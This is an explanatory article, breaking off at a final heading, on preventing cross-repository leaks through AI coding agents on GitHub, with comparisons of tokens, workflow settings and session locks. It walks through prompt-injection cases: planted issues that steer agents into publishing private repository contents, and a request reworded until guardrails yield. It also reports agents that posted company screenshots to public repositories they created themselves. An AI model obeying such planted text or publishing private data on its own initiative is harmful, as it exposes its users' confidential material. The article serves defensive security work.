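# How GitHub, GitLab and agent vendors limit what repository-connected agents can reach and who can start them

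## What repository-connected agents are and what a cross-repository leak requires

A repository-connected agent is an AI agent that can read from, and often write to, repositories on a code-hosting platform such as GitHub or GitLab. Developers use these agents to sort bug reports, fix bugs and write tests. The agent runs a large language model in a loop. The model requests a tool action, such as listing the open issues, opening a file or posting a comment. An ordinary program then carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. One continuous run of this loop is a session, and anything the agent has read in a session can affect what it does next.

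That matters because many different people write the text. An agent may read a company's private source code and, moments later, a bug report from a stranger. Since 2025 security researchers have shown that the stranger's text can steer the agent into publishing private material. A cross-repository leak occurs when content from a private repository ends up, through an agent, where someone without access to that repository can read it.

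### Repositories, issues and tokens

A repository holds a project's code and other files, along with each file's revision history. According to GitHub's *About repositories*, everyone on the internet can read a public repository, while a private one is open only to its owner, people the owner has shared it with and, if an organisation owns it, certain members of that organisation.

Suppose an organisation called Acme has two repositories. The public one, acme/site, holds the code for its website. The private one, acme/billing, holds the code that charges customers, along with notes on prices and individual accounts. Acme's developers work in both and want an agent to help.

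An issue is a post on the platform that reports a bug or asks for something, and others can comment under it. A pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request) is a proposal to merge changes from one branch, a parallel version of the code, into another. Someone with no rights over acme/site can copy it, change the copy and open a pull request from there. Because acme/site is public, anyone can read its issues, comments and pull requests, including pull requests that Acme never accepts.

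Anyone with a GitHub account can also open an issue in acme/site. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone who can read a repository can open an issue in it, unless an administrator has turned issues off. Since June 2026, administrators have also been able to limit new issues to people with write access, which is permission to push changes to a repository. Platforms use write access as the mark of a trusted user. The limit is off by default, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026), and GitHub attributed the change to the workload that floods of poor submissions create for maintainers, not to a leak.

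A program identifies itself to the platform with a token, a credential that grants it set permissions on set repositories. On GitHub, an agent's token determines what it can reach. Suppose a developer at Acme gives an agent a token that grants access to both acme/billing and acme/site. GitHub will then serve the agent's request for a file in acme/billing whether the developer wanted the file or a stranger's comment in acme/site prompted the request, because the token is valid in both cases.

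### Three ways of connecting an agent

Many developers connect an assistant on their own computer to their repositories. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that uses it to offer tools to an agent. GitHub publishes an official MCP server that exposes repositories, issues and pull requests. The server works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, so the agent can reach the user's private repositories as well as the public ones. Here the trigger, meaning the event that starts a run and the person or program behind it, is the developer's own request.

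A second arrangement puts the agent on the platform. GitHub's is the Copilot cloud agent, which a developer can start by assigning it an issue. The agent receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, along with any instructions the developer adds. It then does the work, opens a pull request and asks for a review. It ignores comments added to the issue after the assignment, and on pull requests it answers only people with write access. A trusted person therefore starts the run, but a stranger may have written the entire issue. GitHub also lets outside agents, including Claude and OpenAI Codex, work directly in repositories. In June 2026 it extended to their code the automatic security checks that Copilot's code already received (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

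In the third arrangement, an event in a repository, such as someone opening an issue, starts the agent automatically. GitHub Actions is GitHub's system for running tasks in response to such events. GitHub Agentic Workflows builds on it by letting a team write instructions in Markdown, a plain-text format, which an AI agent follows each time the event occurs. Levi's *GitLost* reported in July 2026 that such a workflow had posted private content as a public comment. This arrangement now overlaps with the hosted agent, since GitHub also offers automations that start the Copilot cloud agent when an issue is opened.

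For Acme, the choice largely determines how closely a person oversees the agent's handling of a stranger's text. A developer using an MCP server may be watching each step. With a hosted agent, someone has at least chosen the issue. If a workflow runs on every new issue, a stranger can both start the agent and give it text to read by opening an issue.

### The Invariant Labs demonstration

Prompt injection is text planted where an agent will read it and follow it as instructions. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on GitHub's MCP server, carried out that May by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, two researchers at the Zurich security company. They set up a user with one public repository and several private ones, and gave Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant, access to all of them. They then planted an issue containing instructions for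 the agent in the public repository. When the user made an ordinary request to look at the open issues, the agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the planted one, fetched private material and put it in a pull request in the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, a plan to move abroad and a salary.

The stranger was entitled to open an issue, the token was valid for the private repositories, and the user had given the agent the ability to open pull requests. Invariant Labs therefore blamed the architecture of the whole system and said GitHub could not fix it by patching the server alone. The company stood to gain from that diagnosis because it sells a product that enforces rules on agents, among them a proposed limit of one repository per session. The diagnosis is still right, because each step was a permitted use of a working tool.

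As a safeguard, Claude Desktop asked the user before each tool call. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner observed that many users choose to allow every call in advance and stop looking. Users who keep the prompts on also grow tired of them, a problem that DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes as confirmation fatigue. The prompts protect only users who read the details of every action.

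### The three conditions, and a fourth premise

The demonstration generalises to a short argument. Let the attacker be someone who cannot read acme/billing.

1. In one session, the agent reads text that the attacker wrote.
2. In that session, the agent can read private data.
3. In that session, the agent can write where the attacker can read.
4. The model complies with the attacker's text.

If all four hold, the private data reaches the attacker. The first three are the three conditions and depend on how Acme has set up the agent, while the fourth depends on how the model behaves on a given day.

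The open-source developer Simon Willison popularised much the same trio as the "lethal trifecta". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison had worried that users would create this combination themselves by using separate tools together. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his comment on the Invariant demonstration, he noted that GitHub's server provided all three on its own.

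Each condition is broader than the demonstration suggests. An attacker's text can arrive in a comment or a pull request as easily as in an issue. The second condition depends on what the agent *can* read, so Acme does not avoid it by giving the agent only tasks that concern the website. The third is the easiest to underestimate because private text can leave through less obvious outlets than pull requests and comments. When a repository is public, GitHub also makes its GitHub Actions history and logs visible to everyone, so any private text that an agent prints into such a log becomes public. Outside GitHub, Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as an outlet, even if it only loads an image, because the request can carry data to whoever runs the receiving server.

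The conditions must be met "in one session". An agent that reads a hostile issue today and opens acme/billing tomorrow does not meet them if it remembers nothing from today. But products do carry memory between sessions. GitHub has Copilot remember context from earlier sessions on the same pull request, and when it does, text from an earlier session can still influence a later one.

### Why security cannot rest on the fourth premise

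Training the model to refuse injected instructions may not reliably prevent a leak while the three conditions hold. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's comment as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make the model favour the developer's part, and markers can show which part is the stranger's, but neither is a guarantee because the underlying mechanism doesn't distinguish between them.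 The article concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

Experiments with persistent attackers support the same conclusion. Many evaluations replay a fixed list of attacks, whereas a real attacker looks at what failed and tries something else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to half the time against some of the defences that had looked best against the fixed list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that work by rearranging or marking the prompt.

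In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking program made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups, refining its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held, through 15,000 attacks, used ordinary application code to check the model's output before releasing it. Such a check would probably be harder to do well at Acme. In the test it guarded a few embedded secrets, and a program can detect a known secret far more reliably than a paraphrase of someone's billing notes.

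Recent large models provide the best evidence on the other side, and it is substantial. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model. This is real progress from fourteen months earlier, when injections that Invariant Labs called relatively simplistic succeeded against Claude 4 Opus.

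An operator is still at risk, because an attacker can open issues for free, repeatedly and at many organisations. If the Gray Swan rate carried over to GitHub issues, fifteen tries at each of a thousand organisations like Acme would yield about twenty leaks. Willison similarly argues that catching 95% of attacks, as some products advertise, is a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can look for the other 5%.

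A good score in one setting is also not a safe guide to another. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one success in 200 would have been almost certain at a rate of 17.8%, so some cases evidently resisted every attempt. The coding result, zero successes in 200 attempts, is compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate as high as about 1.5%, and that calculation assumes the attempts are random samples, which a determined attacker's are not.

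Users of GitHub's MCP server choose which agent and model to attach, which is a further reason why GitHub cannot base a guarantee on the agent or model behaving well. Invariant Labs stressed that the problem affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model.

### Closing and narrowing

A control therefore closes the leak if it removes one of the three conditions no matter what the model does. A control that only makes the leak rarer or smaller narrows it.

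The test can be applied by imagining that the attacker, instead of the model, chooses every tool call. If the attacker still could not move anything from acme/billing to a place they can read, the control closes the leak. David C recommends thinking about the damage in roughly this way, as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

An instruction telling the agent to keep private material private fails, since the attacker would ignore it. A filter for suspicious wording in issues also fails, because the attacker can reword. Asking the developer to approve each call makes the leak harder, but only narrows it, because the outcome depends on whether a tired person notices. GitHub's June 2026 limit on who may open issues does not depend on the model, but it also only narrows the leak if Acme uses it alone, because strangers can still send text in pull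 requests, for which GitHub has a separate setting. A token that opens only acme/site removes the second condition, provided the session has no other route to private data. Even a model that obeyed every instruction from the attacker could not then leak acme/billing.

Whether a control closes the leak depends on its configuration, and an optional setting closes nothing at an organisation that leaves it off. Closing the leak can also prevent useful work. Acme may want an agent that answers customers' public issues by consulting the billing code. That job needs all three conditions, so any control that closed the leak would also end the job, and Acme could only narrow the leak. Narrowing it is still worthwhile, though David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

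### Neighbouring harms

Prompt injection against a repository-connected agent can do other damage, and a control against one harm may do little about another.

One is the theft of a secret, such as a password or a token. The Hacker News (2026) described a flaw named RoguePilot, in which text in a GitHub issue led Copilot to leak a GITHUB_TOKEN, a privileged credential, from the development environment a user had opened from that issue. A thief with a token can act on the platform without the agent, on whatever the token opens, for as long as it works. If Acme's stolen token opens acme/billing, the thief can take the private code too, and limits on what the agent can read and write do not apply to the thief.

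The other is damage to the repository the agent works in, such as bad code in acme/site. This requires no private data. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists the agent's ability to push code and its access to sensitive information as separate risks with separate remedies. The agent can push only to branches set aside for it, and the person who requested the work cannot approve the resulting pull request. These are sensible protections for the code, but they do not stop a cross-repository leak. Anyone can read a pull request in a public repository as soon as it opens, so the private content has already been published by the time a reviewer rejects it.

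Private material can also leak without an attacker. In September 2026 researchers at Glow Labs reported that coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that GitHub's image upload for pull requests works only in the browser, while agents work from the command line. When asked to show that a fix worked, some agents found another way to display their screenshots. One manufacturer's agent created a new public repository in the developer's personal account and posted images of a utility company's billing records to it. No hostile text was present, so the first of the three conditions was missing, and hiding strangers' comments from these agents would not have prevented the leaks. Only a limit on what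 the agents could read or where they could publish would have helped.

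## Which repositories a token can open

GitHub enforces a token's limits on its own servers, so even a misled model cannot open a private repository that the token doesn't cover. The level of protection depends on which of GitHub's several types of credential the agent holds.

### The credentials an agent may hold

A personal access token is a credential that a GitHub user creates to let a program act as that user. The older type, now called classic, has the widest reach. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, it opens every repository in the organisations its owner can access and in the owner's personal account. The owner can limit the token to broad categories of permission, called scopes, but not to particular repositories. The `repo` scope covers every private repository the owner can open. GitHub also allows classic tokens to have no expiry date.

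GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens that October, more than two years before the Invariant Labs demonstration, so they were not a response to leaks through agents. The user first selects one person or organisation as the owner, then selects from that owner's repositories. The user also chooses from more than 50 permissions, so a token might let a program read code and write comments but not push changes. According to the same GitHub guide, an organisation can require its owners to approve any fine-grained token that can access its resources.

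A developer who connects an assistant to the MCP server that GitHub hosts can sign in through a browser instead of creating a token. The sign-in uses OAuth, a standard that gives an application its own token once the user approves it. Which repositories that token can open depends on whether the application's maker registered it with GitHub as an OAuth app or a GitHub App, though the approval screen looks similar for both. An OAuth app's token works much like a classic token and can open every repository the user can, within the approved scopes and any restrictions the organisation places on outside applications. A GitHub App's token can open a private repository only if the user has access to it and an administrator has also made it available to the app.

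A GitHub App can also act on its own behalf rather than a user's. An administrator installs it and decides whether it may open all of the organisation's repositories or only some. The app then requests an installation access token, which expires after an hour. The request can limit the token to as many as 500 named repositories and a reduced set of permissions, but it can't exceed what the administrator granted. If the request names no repositories, the token covers every repository in the installation, according to a copy of GitHub's API reference kept by AprovanLabs.

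GitHub Actions creates an installation token, GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of each job. GitHub limits the token's permissions to the repository that contains the workflow. The workflow's author can change what the token may do in that repository, but cannot use it to open another private repository.

| Credential | Private repositories it opens | Permissions | Lifetime | Who chooses the repositories |
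|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | All that its owner can open | Broad scopes | Can be unlimited | Nobody; it follows the owner's access |
| Fine-grained token | Chosen ones, under one owner | More than 50 separate permissions | Set by the user, within the organisation's policy | The user; the organisation may require approval |
| OAuth sign-in to the hosted MCP server | Up to all that the user can open | Those the application requests and the user approves | Depends on the application | The user's access, sometimes narrowed by an administrator |
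| GitHub App installation token | All or some of those in the installation | Up to those granted to the app | One hour | The administrator; the app can narrow the choice |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | The workflow's own repository | Set per workflow or per job | Until the job ends, or a maximum lifetime | GitHub |

A short token lifetime helps stop a thief from using a stolen token later, but it does little to prevent a cross-repository leak, which an agent can complete within a minute of reading hostile text.

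### Acme with a broad token and a narrow one

Suppose a developer at Acme also belongs to a second organisation, a charity, and keeps private notes in a personal repository. The developer creates a classic token with the repo scope, gives it to an assistant and asks for a summary of the open issues in acme/site. An attacker wrote one of those issues. The token lets the assistant open acme/billing, the charity's private code and the personal notes, and post in acme/site. All three conditions hold, and the damage could extend to the charity, which has nothing to do with Acme's website. The agent in the Invariant Labs demonstration had similarly broad access.

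The developer could instead create a fine-grained token with Acme as the owner and acme/site as the only repository, and give it permission to read code and to read and write issues and pull requests. Even if an attacker chose every call the assistant made with this token, a request for a file in acme/billing would fail, and GitHub would return the same "not found" as for a repository that does not exist. The attacker could still fill acme/site with foolish comments, but none of them could contain anything from acme/billing, the charity or the personal notes.

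This restriction causes problems when a task involves both repositories. For example, if the website has to show the prices that the billing code charges, the assistant can no longer look them up. One compromise is a token that can read both repositories but write to neither, on the theory that an agent that can't write can't publish anything. Noma Security's GitLost demonstration tests that theory, because the agent had read-only access to private repositories.

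### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Levi, a researcher at Noma, published GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub had released as a preview in February. Noma sells security products for AI agents. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma demonstrated the attack on its own repositories, so no customer lost data.

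The workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. The permissions declared in the workflow file that Levi made public allow only reading the workflow's own repository and posting a comment. But the agent could also read other repositories, including private ones, because the researchers had supplied another credential. Sunil, in *GitHub Is Falling Apart Before Our Very Eyes*, identifies it as an optional personal access token with read access to every repository in the organisation.

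The researchers then opened an issue in the public repository that resembled a routine request from a colleague. Once the issue had an assignee, the agent fetched the README, a project's introductory file, from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that the agent also looked in another public repository, which had no README. The private README contained only a few words of placeholder text. A real organisation could have exposed far more, since a token that can read a repository's README can generally read its source code too.

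Levi says a GitHub automation assigned the issue, but according to MCP Directory's commentary on Levi's demonstration, the researchers assigned it themselves. The difference affects how easily a stranger could have repeated this exact attack, though Levi reports that workflows with other triggers behaved the same way.

GitHub's guardrails against this behaviour depended on the model recognising and refusing a bad request. The model refused when the request stood alone. Levi kept rewording it, as an attacker would, and a slight change led the model to treat the request as part of its ordinary work. Expert Insights attributes the refusals to GitHub Copilot, but the published workflow file lists Claude Opus 4.6. If the file is right, the same model had withstood every attack in Anthropic's constrained coding tests.

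The read-only token did not prevent the leak because the agent used it only to read the private file, not to publish. GitHub Agentic Workflows passed the agent's proposed comment to a separate job, which posted the file's contents publicly using its own credential. Checking either credential alone would have revealed nothing alarming.

### Vulnerability or misconfiguration

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* adopted the description. Levi reasons, according to DevOps.com's *‘GitLost’ Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, that the agent's permissions and its inputs come from different places. An organisation gives the agent access to many repositories so that it can understand how they fit together. The agent works on text from a public page and posts its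 comment on the same page. The attacker needs no stolen password and no access to anything private.

Several developers disagreed in comments under the issue Levi had published. They pointed out that someone had to create the extra token by hand, extend it to private repositories and attach it to an agent that answers the public. They argued that GitHub could not prevent a customer from doing that, and that its documentation already advised keeping access to the minimum.

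They were right about the default, which GitHub had documented before Levi published the disclosure. In its reference for the workflows' GitHub tools, GitHub stated that an agent can read the current repository and public ones, but needs additional authentication to read other private repositories. GitHub repeats this in its FAQ and adds that the agent's job starts with read-only permissions and does not automatically receive the repository's secrets. If Acme ran a workflow in acme/site with these defaults, the agent could not open acme/billing, so the default prevents a leak by this route.

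MCP Directory defends Levi by arguing that any demonstration has to set up the weakness it demonstrates, and that the useful question is how many organisations have attached a similar token. Nobody in the dispute has that figure. The argument has some merit, because GitHub offers the wider access as a supported feature, and the guardrails it had added for this case failed. But the extra token was a more serious fault than the weak guardrails, because without it no phrasing would have opened the private repository. Better guardrails would only have made the next attacker search longer for a phrasing that worked.

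GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish but did not respond to questions from The Register, according to The Next Web's account of Levi's findings. Noma had proposed a documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had not added as of July 2026. MCP Directory also found no code change at that time, though GitHub later introduced a rule about data flowing from private to public repositories.

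### Why people still grant broad tokens

Much of the demand for access to multiple repositories is legitimate. A change to a shared library can break code in a dozen repositories, and an agent that can read only one of them cannot find the broken code in the other eleven. According to GitHub's FAQ, agentic workflows can read other repositories if the author supplies a personal access token. The FAQ also links to a guide on coordinating work across repositories.

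Fine-grained tokens also can't do everything classic ones can. Each covers a single owner, so a developer who works for two organisations needs two of them, and a few of GitHub's APIs accept only classic tokens. A developer who hits one of these limits mid-task can get around it by creating a classic token, and may never replace it with a fine-grained one.

GitHub's set-up instructions also make it easy to grant broad access. For an agentic workflow that needs more access, the GitHub reference advises creating a fine-grained token and selecting either specific repositories or "All repositories". Before GitLost, the instructions for this step included no warning about workflows that read strangers' issues. They do mention a GitHub App as a more secure alternative. A separate setting can restrict the agent to some of the token's repositories, but if the workflow author leaves it out, the agent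 can reach all of them.

If an author stores the extra token under a name that GitHub Agentic Workflows recognises, the system will use it even if the workflow file doesn't mention it. Somebody at Acme might add the token for one workflow that compares acme/site with acme/billing. If a colleague later wrote a workflow to answer public issues in acme/site, it would probably get the same access without the colleague asking for it, and a reviewer reading its file would see only modest permissions. Sunil has a related complaint, that access across an organisation is easy to switch on and easy to forget.

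DevOps.com's *GitHub Agentic Workflows* page reports that GitHub's agentic workflows can now run on the built-in GITHUB_TOKEN, so developers no longer have to create, store and replace a personal token just to run them. This reduces the number of long-lived credentials. Teams that want an agent to read a second private repository must still supply a credential with broader access.

### Permissions for each step

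Even a token limited to one repository may allow more than a task requires. A job in GitHub Actions consists of steps that run in order. One step might fetch the code, the next run a tool from an outside developer, and the last post a result. GitHub lets a workflow's author set permissions for the whole workflow or for a job, but not for a step, so the outside tool also gets the permissions needed to post the result.

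*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, December 2025) presents a system that sets permissions separately for each step of a job. It uses a modified version of GitHub's runner, the program that carries out a job, which an organisation can host itself. No step receives the real GITHUB_TOKEN. Before each step begins, a separate controller issues a substitute token that works only during that step, and the runner routes the step's GitHub requests through the controller. The controller infers which permission each request needs from the request's type and address. If the step's policy allows that permission, the controller inserts the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise, it refuses the request. If a step bypasses the controller, it reaches GitHub with only the substitute token, which GitHub does not accept.

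Developers can base these policies on a record of what the workflow does. They first run it in an observation mode, in which the controller records the permissions each step uses, and then review the record before enforcing it. The record may miss a rarely used path through the code. In that case the controller blocks a legitimate request, and the developer has to amend the policy.

In an updated evaluation with data from October 2026, Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs in workflows from GitHub's most-starred repositories. They classed 46.3% as overprivileged, meaning that at least one step held a permission that only another step needed. Among jobs with several steps whose needs they could determine, the share was about 97%. This strict definition counts even surplus permission to read things that anyone can read in a public repository. The researchers observed 39 of the jobs as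 they ran and found 38 overprivileged. When they disregarded these harmless reads, the number fell to 14.

In a set of 42 overprivileged jobs, an average of about six steps per job had write access but only one needed it, so Granite could remove that access from roughly 83.3% of those steps. It blocked all ten staged attacks, including attempts to bypass it. Steps took 7.9% longer on average with Granite. In a separate compatibility test of 48 jobs, 39 ran successfully, eight failed with or without Granite, and one failed because Granite deliberately withholds a form of access that could let a step escape its container.

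Granite would do little to protect Acme from a cross-repository leak. It controls only GITHUB_TOKEN, which is already limited to a single repository, and Moazen and colleagues place personal access tokens outside its scope. It would not have stopped GitLost, in which the agent read the private file with another credential and the workflow permitted it to write the comment. Granite is useful for limiting the damage when someone has tampered with one of the tools in a job, for example to make it insert malicious code using the job's permissions.

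### Whether a one-repository token closes the leak

If the token opens only acme/site, an attacker who chooses every call the agent makes with it still gets nothing from acme/billing. This protection fails if the session has another route to private data, as it often does on a developer's own computer. The MCP server may use the narrow token while GitHub's command-line program is still signed in with access to the developer's whole account, and a copy of acme/billing may be in a nearby folder. An agent that can run commands can read acme/billing through either one.

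The agent can therefore read everything its credentials and files make available, and write everywhere they allow. Two tokens that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. If Acme gives one session a token that can only read acme/billing and another that can only post in acme/site, it has recreated the arrangement in GitLost. Acme has to consider all the credentials in a session together, or put the agent behind a gateway that refuses calls to a second repository.

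It also matters which repository the token opens. A token for acme/billing alone covers no more repositories than one for acme/site alone, but it gives the agent private data from the start. An attacker's text might reach the agent in a customer's error report that a colleague pastes into an issue there. The agent might then be able to leak the data through another repository. Haulos, in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, found that a GitHub App token restricted to chosen repositories could still open issues in other public ones. The risk depends on the credential, since among personal access tokens, GitHub allows only classic ones to write to public repositories outside the user's own account and organisations. If an agent reads outsiders' text, limiting its token to one repository reliably prevents the leak only if that repository contains nothing private.

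Even a public repository like acme/site may contain private information, such as unpublished security reports and automatic alerts about unfixed flaws. GitHub shows these only to people with the right permissions, but an agent can read them if the workflow's author gives its token those permissions. If the agent repeated an alert in a comment, it would tell attackers where to look. The same three conditions produce this leak, although it isn't strictly a cross-repository leak because nothing comes from a second repository. Acme can prevent it by leaving those permissions off the token.

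A project's settings can also hold secrets, such as passwords and keys for its workflows. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could reach the workflow's Anthropic API key and potentially other credentials when it ran in GitHub Actions and processed text from issues. Anthropic blocked that access in version 2.1.128 after Microsoft disclosed the problem. If one of the other credentials had been a token for acme/billing, limiting the agent's own token would not have protected that repository.

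Private repositories raise a different problem when outsiders can read them. Suppose Acme shares a private repository, acme/partners, with the employees of a web design agency, and gives an agent a token for both acme/partners and acme/billing. An agency employee can write an issue in acme/partners and read the agent's reply, which may contain billing code. Checking only whether a repository is public would miss this problem. To be safe, everyone who can read a place where the agent writes must already have the right to read everything the agent can read. A token for acme/partners alone satisfies this rule for the repository's contents if the agent cannot send data anywhere else.

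Acme has less control over any agents that the agency's employees connect themselves. GitHub classes people outside an organisation who have access to particular repositories as outside collaborators, and they can reach the organisation's repositories only with classic tokens. If an employee creates a classic token so that an agent can work on acme/partners, the agent can also open any other client's private repositories that the employee can open. If the agent reads public issues for one of those clients, a stranger who posts an issue there could reach Acme's material through the agent. Acme could offer the agency an agent that runs on an installation token limited to acme/partners, so that employees don't need to supply personal tokens.

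## Sessions confined to one repository

A session lock restricts an agent to one repository for a single session, whereas a narrow token limits the agent in every task it performs. The token may allow access to every repository at Acme, but a program outside the model lets the session access only one. A developer could use the same assistant and token on acme/billing in the morning and acme/site in the afternoon, in separate sessions.

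The lock protects Acme whichever repository the session is locked to. A session locked to acme/site may read a stranger's issue, but it cannot read acme/billing. If the session is locked to acme/billing instead, it can read private code and perhaps some hostile text, but it cannot post in any repository that strangers can read. Restricting a token to chosen repositories doesn't always prevent such posts, since Haulos found that some of these tokens can still open issues in other public repositories.

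Someone can name the permitted repository before the session starts, so an attacker's text cannot change the choice. Alternatively, the agent's first action can determine which repository the session is confined to.

### The rule Invariant Labs proposed

In May 2025, Invariant Labs published a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, alongside its description of an attack on GitHub's MCP server. The company argued that token permissions are often too rigid for agents, and recommended checking each tool call as it happens. Under the rule, which was written for the company's own product, a repository call is a violation if it names a different repository or owner from an earlier call in the same session.

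Suppose a developer asks the assistant for the open issues in acme/site. The first call goes through because there is no earlier call to compare it with, and it restricts the session to acme/site. The agent then reads a planted issue and requests a file from acme/billing. The repository names differ, so the rule stops the request however the model interpreted the issue. If the session had begun in acme/billing, the rule would have stopped the agent from later commenting in acme/site. Comparing owners matters too, because an attacker could create a public repository called "billing" under another account. If the rule compared only repository names, an agent whose session began in acme/billing could write there.

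The rule covers only the actions on its list, and it relies on each call naming a repository. A tool that searches all of a developer's code by keyword might return lines from acme/billing without naming it, so Acme would have to remove that tool or restrict it separately. The rule also applies only to traffic that passes through Invariant's software, so an agent that can run GitHub's command-line program can bypass it.

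Locking a session to the first repository the assistant accesses can also lock it to the wrong one. If the assistant looks at acme/billing before starting on the website, the rule blocks the website work for the rest of the session. This failure is safe but irritating, and a developer who runs into it every week may switch the rule off. Naming the repository in advance avoids the problem, but someone has to know which repository the task will need.

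### GitHub's limits on its own agents

The Copilot cloud agent has a built-in limit that lets it access only the repository where it is working, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* gives the same limit and adds that the agent can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`, which keeps it off the default branch. It can push to only one branch per task. Microsoft presents these as general limits on the agent's permissions and does not connect them to a disclosure.

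Of the two, only the repository limit prevents a cross-repository leak. If someone at Acme assigns the agent a stranger's issue in acme/site, the agent cannot use its own access to fetch anything from acme/billing, even if the model follows every instruction in the issue. Acme would still have to consider any tool that an administrator connects to the agent with a separate credential, because that tool might have access to acme/billing.

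In GitHub Agentic Workflows, confining the agent to one repository is optional. A workflow's author can use the `allowed-repos` setting to limit which repositories the agent can reach through GitHub's tools. According to GitHub's reference as of the end of May 2026, `current` permits only the repository where the workflow runs, and `public` permits only public repositories. The author can also list repositories by name or use a pattern. If the author omits the setting, it defaults to `all`, which permits everything the token can access.

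That default matters once somebody adds a broader credential, as Noma's researchers did for GitLost. Either `current` or `public` should have stopped their agent from reading the private README. For a workflow in acme/site, `public` protects acme/billing just as `current` does, but still lets the agent look up code in public libraries. GitHub documented the setting before Noma published GitLost in July, so it was not a response to that attack.

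A wildcard pattern can undo this protection. For example, `acme/*` allows the agent to access both acme/site and acme/billing in the same session, along with any repository Acme creates later. The agent can then read a stranger's issue in one repository and private code in another.

### Claude Code and other hosted agents

Anthropic runs Claude Code cloud sessions on virtual machines it manages, and the user chooses which repositories to attach. Anthropic says a session started from the terminal can have only one attached repository, while a session started on the website can have several. A proxy outside the virtual machine handles the session's GitHub traffic. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the proxy blocks API requests for any repository the user has not attached. It also blocks downloads of an unattached repository's source archive, even if the repository is public.

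A user can therefore confine a session to acme/site by attaching only that repository. If the user also attached acme/billing, the two repositories would no longer be separated, because the proxy would serve requests for both.

The documentation is less definite about git, the program that copies code to and from GitHub. Anthropic states the repository limit for API requests and archives, but describes the git client's credential only as "scoped". According to Anthropic, users who connect GitHub through the terminal also give the sessions they start access to every repository their own token can open. With the browser connection, a session can work in a private repository only if someone has installed Anthropic's GitHub App there. To ensure that sessions cannot reach acme/billing, Acme would do better to use the browser connection and leave that repository out of the installation, although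 it could then not use cloud sessions on that repository at all.

In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, a session could push only to its current working branch. By November, the proxy no longer restricted which branches a push could update, and Anthropic directed customers to GitHub's branch protection instead. The change weakens the protection of a project's code but does little to affect whether private material reaches a public repository.

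Two other Anthropic products handle the list differently. In Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers who build their own agents, changing a session's repositories requires starting a new session, according to Anthropic. Claude Tag, which answers requests in Slack, starts each session with no repository checked out. Claude copies one in when a request names it or when someone in the thread asks for it. An administrator decides which repositories each channel may use, so granting a channel only one repository confines its sessions to that repository. If a channel has access to both acme/site and acme/billing, someone in a thread can add the second after Claude has started on the first.

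In GitHub, an administrator approves OpenAI's Codex app and selects the repositories it can access, according to Noibu's *Connecting GitHub to OpenAI Codex*. OpenAI's *Connecting GitHub to ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT retrieving any repository content it has permission to read. Mistral's agent uses a user token limited to the user's permissions or the app's, whichever are narrower, according to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*. These limits apply to the credential, so they are the same for every session. If an administrator selects both of Acme's repositories, the selection doesn't stop a single session from reaching both. Before relying on any of these products, or on Google's Jules, Cursor or Devin, Acme would have to ask whether it also locks each session to one repository.

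### Where a limit can be enforced

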